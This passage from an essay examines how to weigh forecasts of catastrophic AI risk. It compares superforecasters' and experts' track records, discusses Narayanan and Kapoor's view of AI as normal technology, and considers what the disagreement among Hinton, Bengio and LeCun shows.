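Someone who initially trusted both groups equally would need to see about 26 dangers pass harmlessly before considering the superforecasters twice as credible as the experts. A single disaster would favour the experts by about 8 to 1, but nobody could use that evidence if the disaster was human extinction. Brier scores wouldn't help much either. For a danger that passed harmlessly, the experts would score 0.0009 and the superforecasters about 0.00001, a difference too small to notice among the much larger errors on ordinary questions.

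One reply is that governments can't avoid judging the risk. A government that does nothing because it distrusts every estimate is acting as if the danger were small. Governments also prepare for nuclear war, although nobody can calculate its probability from past nuclear wars. A defender of Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that nuclear weapons already exist and that scientists know what they do to cities.

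Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would be worthwhile whether the risk turned out to be large or negligible. They oppose those that make sense only if it is large, such as tight restrictions on AI development. This is sensible when the policies they favour are enough. But if the danger is real and only tight restrictions would prevent it, a government has to decide how seriously to take the danger.

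Their argument also counts against low estimates. A sceptic who puts the risk at one in a million has no better record on such questions than someone who says 20%, and the short-range results of the 2022 tournament gave no reason to prefer the high or the low estimates.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations take time to adopt new tools. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that we don't know whether the true risk is zero but we could learn more through research. They recommend such research, along with making society more resilient to many kinds of harm. We will be able to check their forecast of slow change much sooner than anyone's probability of extinction.

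### Is success in building AI a relevant record?

People who distrust forecasters may prefer to ask the researchers who made modern AI possible. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. All three had pursued this approach when most of their colleagues thought it had little future. That was a difficult judgment about AI itself, so it seems more relevant to alignment than a correct forecast about a virus.

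Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun disagree about how dangerous AI is. Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about the danger, and has said AI might wipe out humanity. Bengio shares his concern and now works on making AI safer. LeCun thinks such fears are badly mistaken and that today's language models lack much of what human-level intelligence requires.

Some people on both sides have this achievement, so an outsider can't use it to judge whether those who fear AI or those who dismiss the danger are right. But it does mean that neither side can plausibly explain the disagreement by saying that everyone on the other side misunderstands the technology.

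The disagreement doesn't show that technical knowledge is useless, or that the two views are equally likely to be true. The two-to-one majority for danger isn't useful evidence either, because three people are a tiny sample and these three have influenced one another for decades. To find out whether achievement in machine learning goes with a particular view of the risk, we would have to compare many accomplished researchers with less accomplished ones. Even if the two groups differed, we would still need some reason to think that the accomplished researchers' achievements made them better judges of the risk.

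Kahneman and Klein's conditions suggest why general judgment might not help with alignment questions. Someone who builds neural networks gets excellent feedback on whether a design works, because the program either improves at its task or doesn't. This work gives them much less practice at predicting how society will use a technology or what goals a far more capable system would have. Kahneman and Klein describe a similar divide in finance, where an analyst may be good at judging whether a company will succeed but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced.

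Researchers who helped build modern AI have also made poor forecasts about it. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Five years later, hospitals still needed radiologists. In early 2022 LeCun said that a language model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, language models could correctly say what happens to the object. Hinton overestimated AI and LeCun underestimated it, though few people understood neural networks better than they did.
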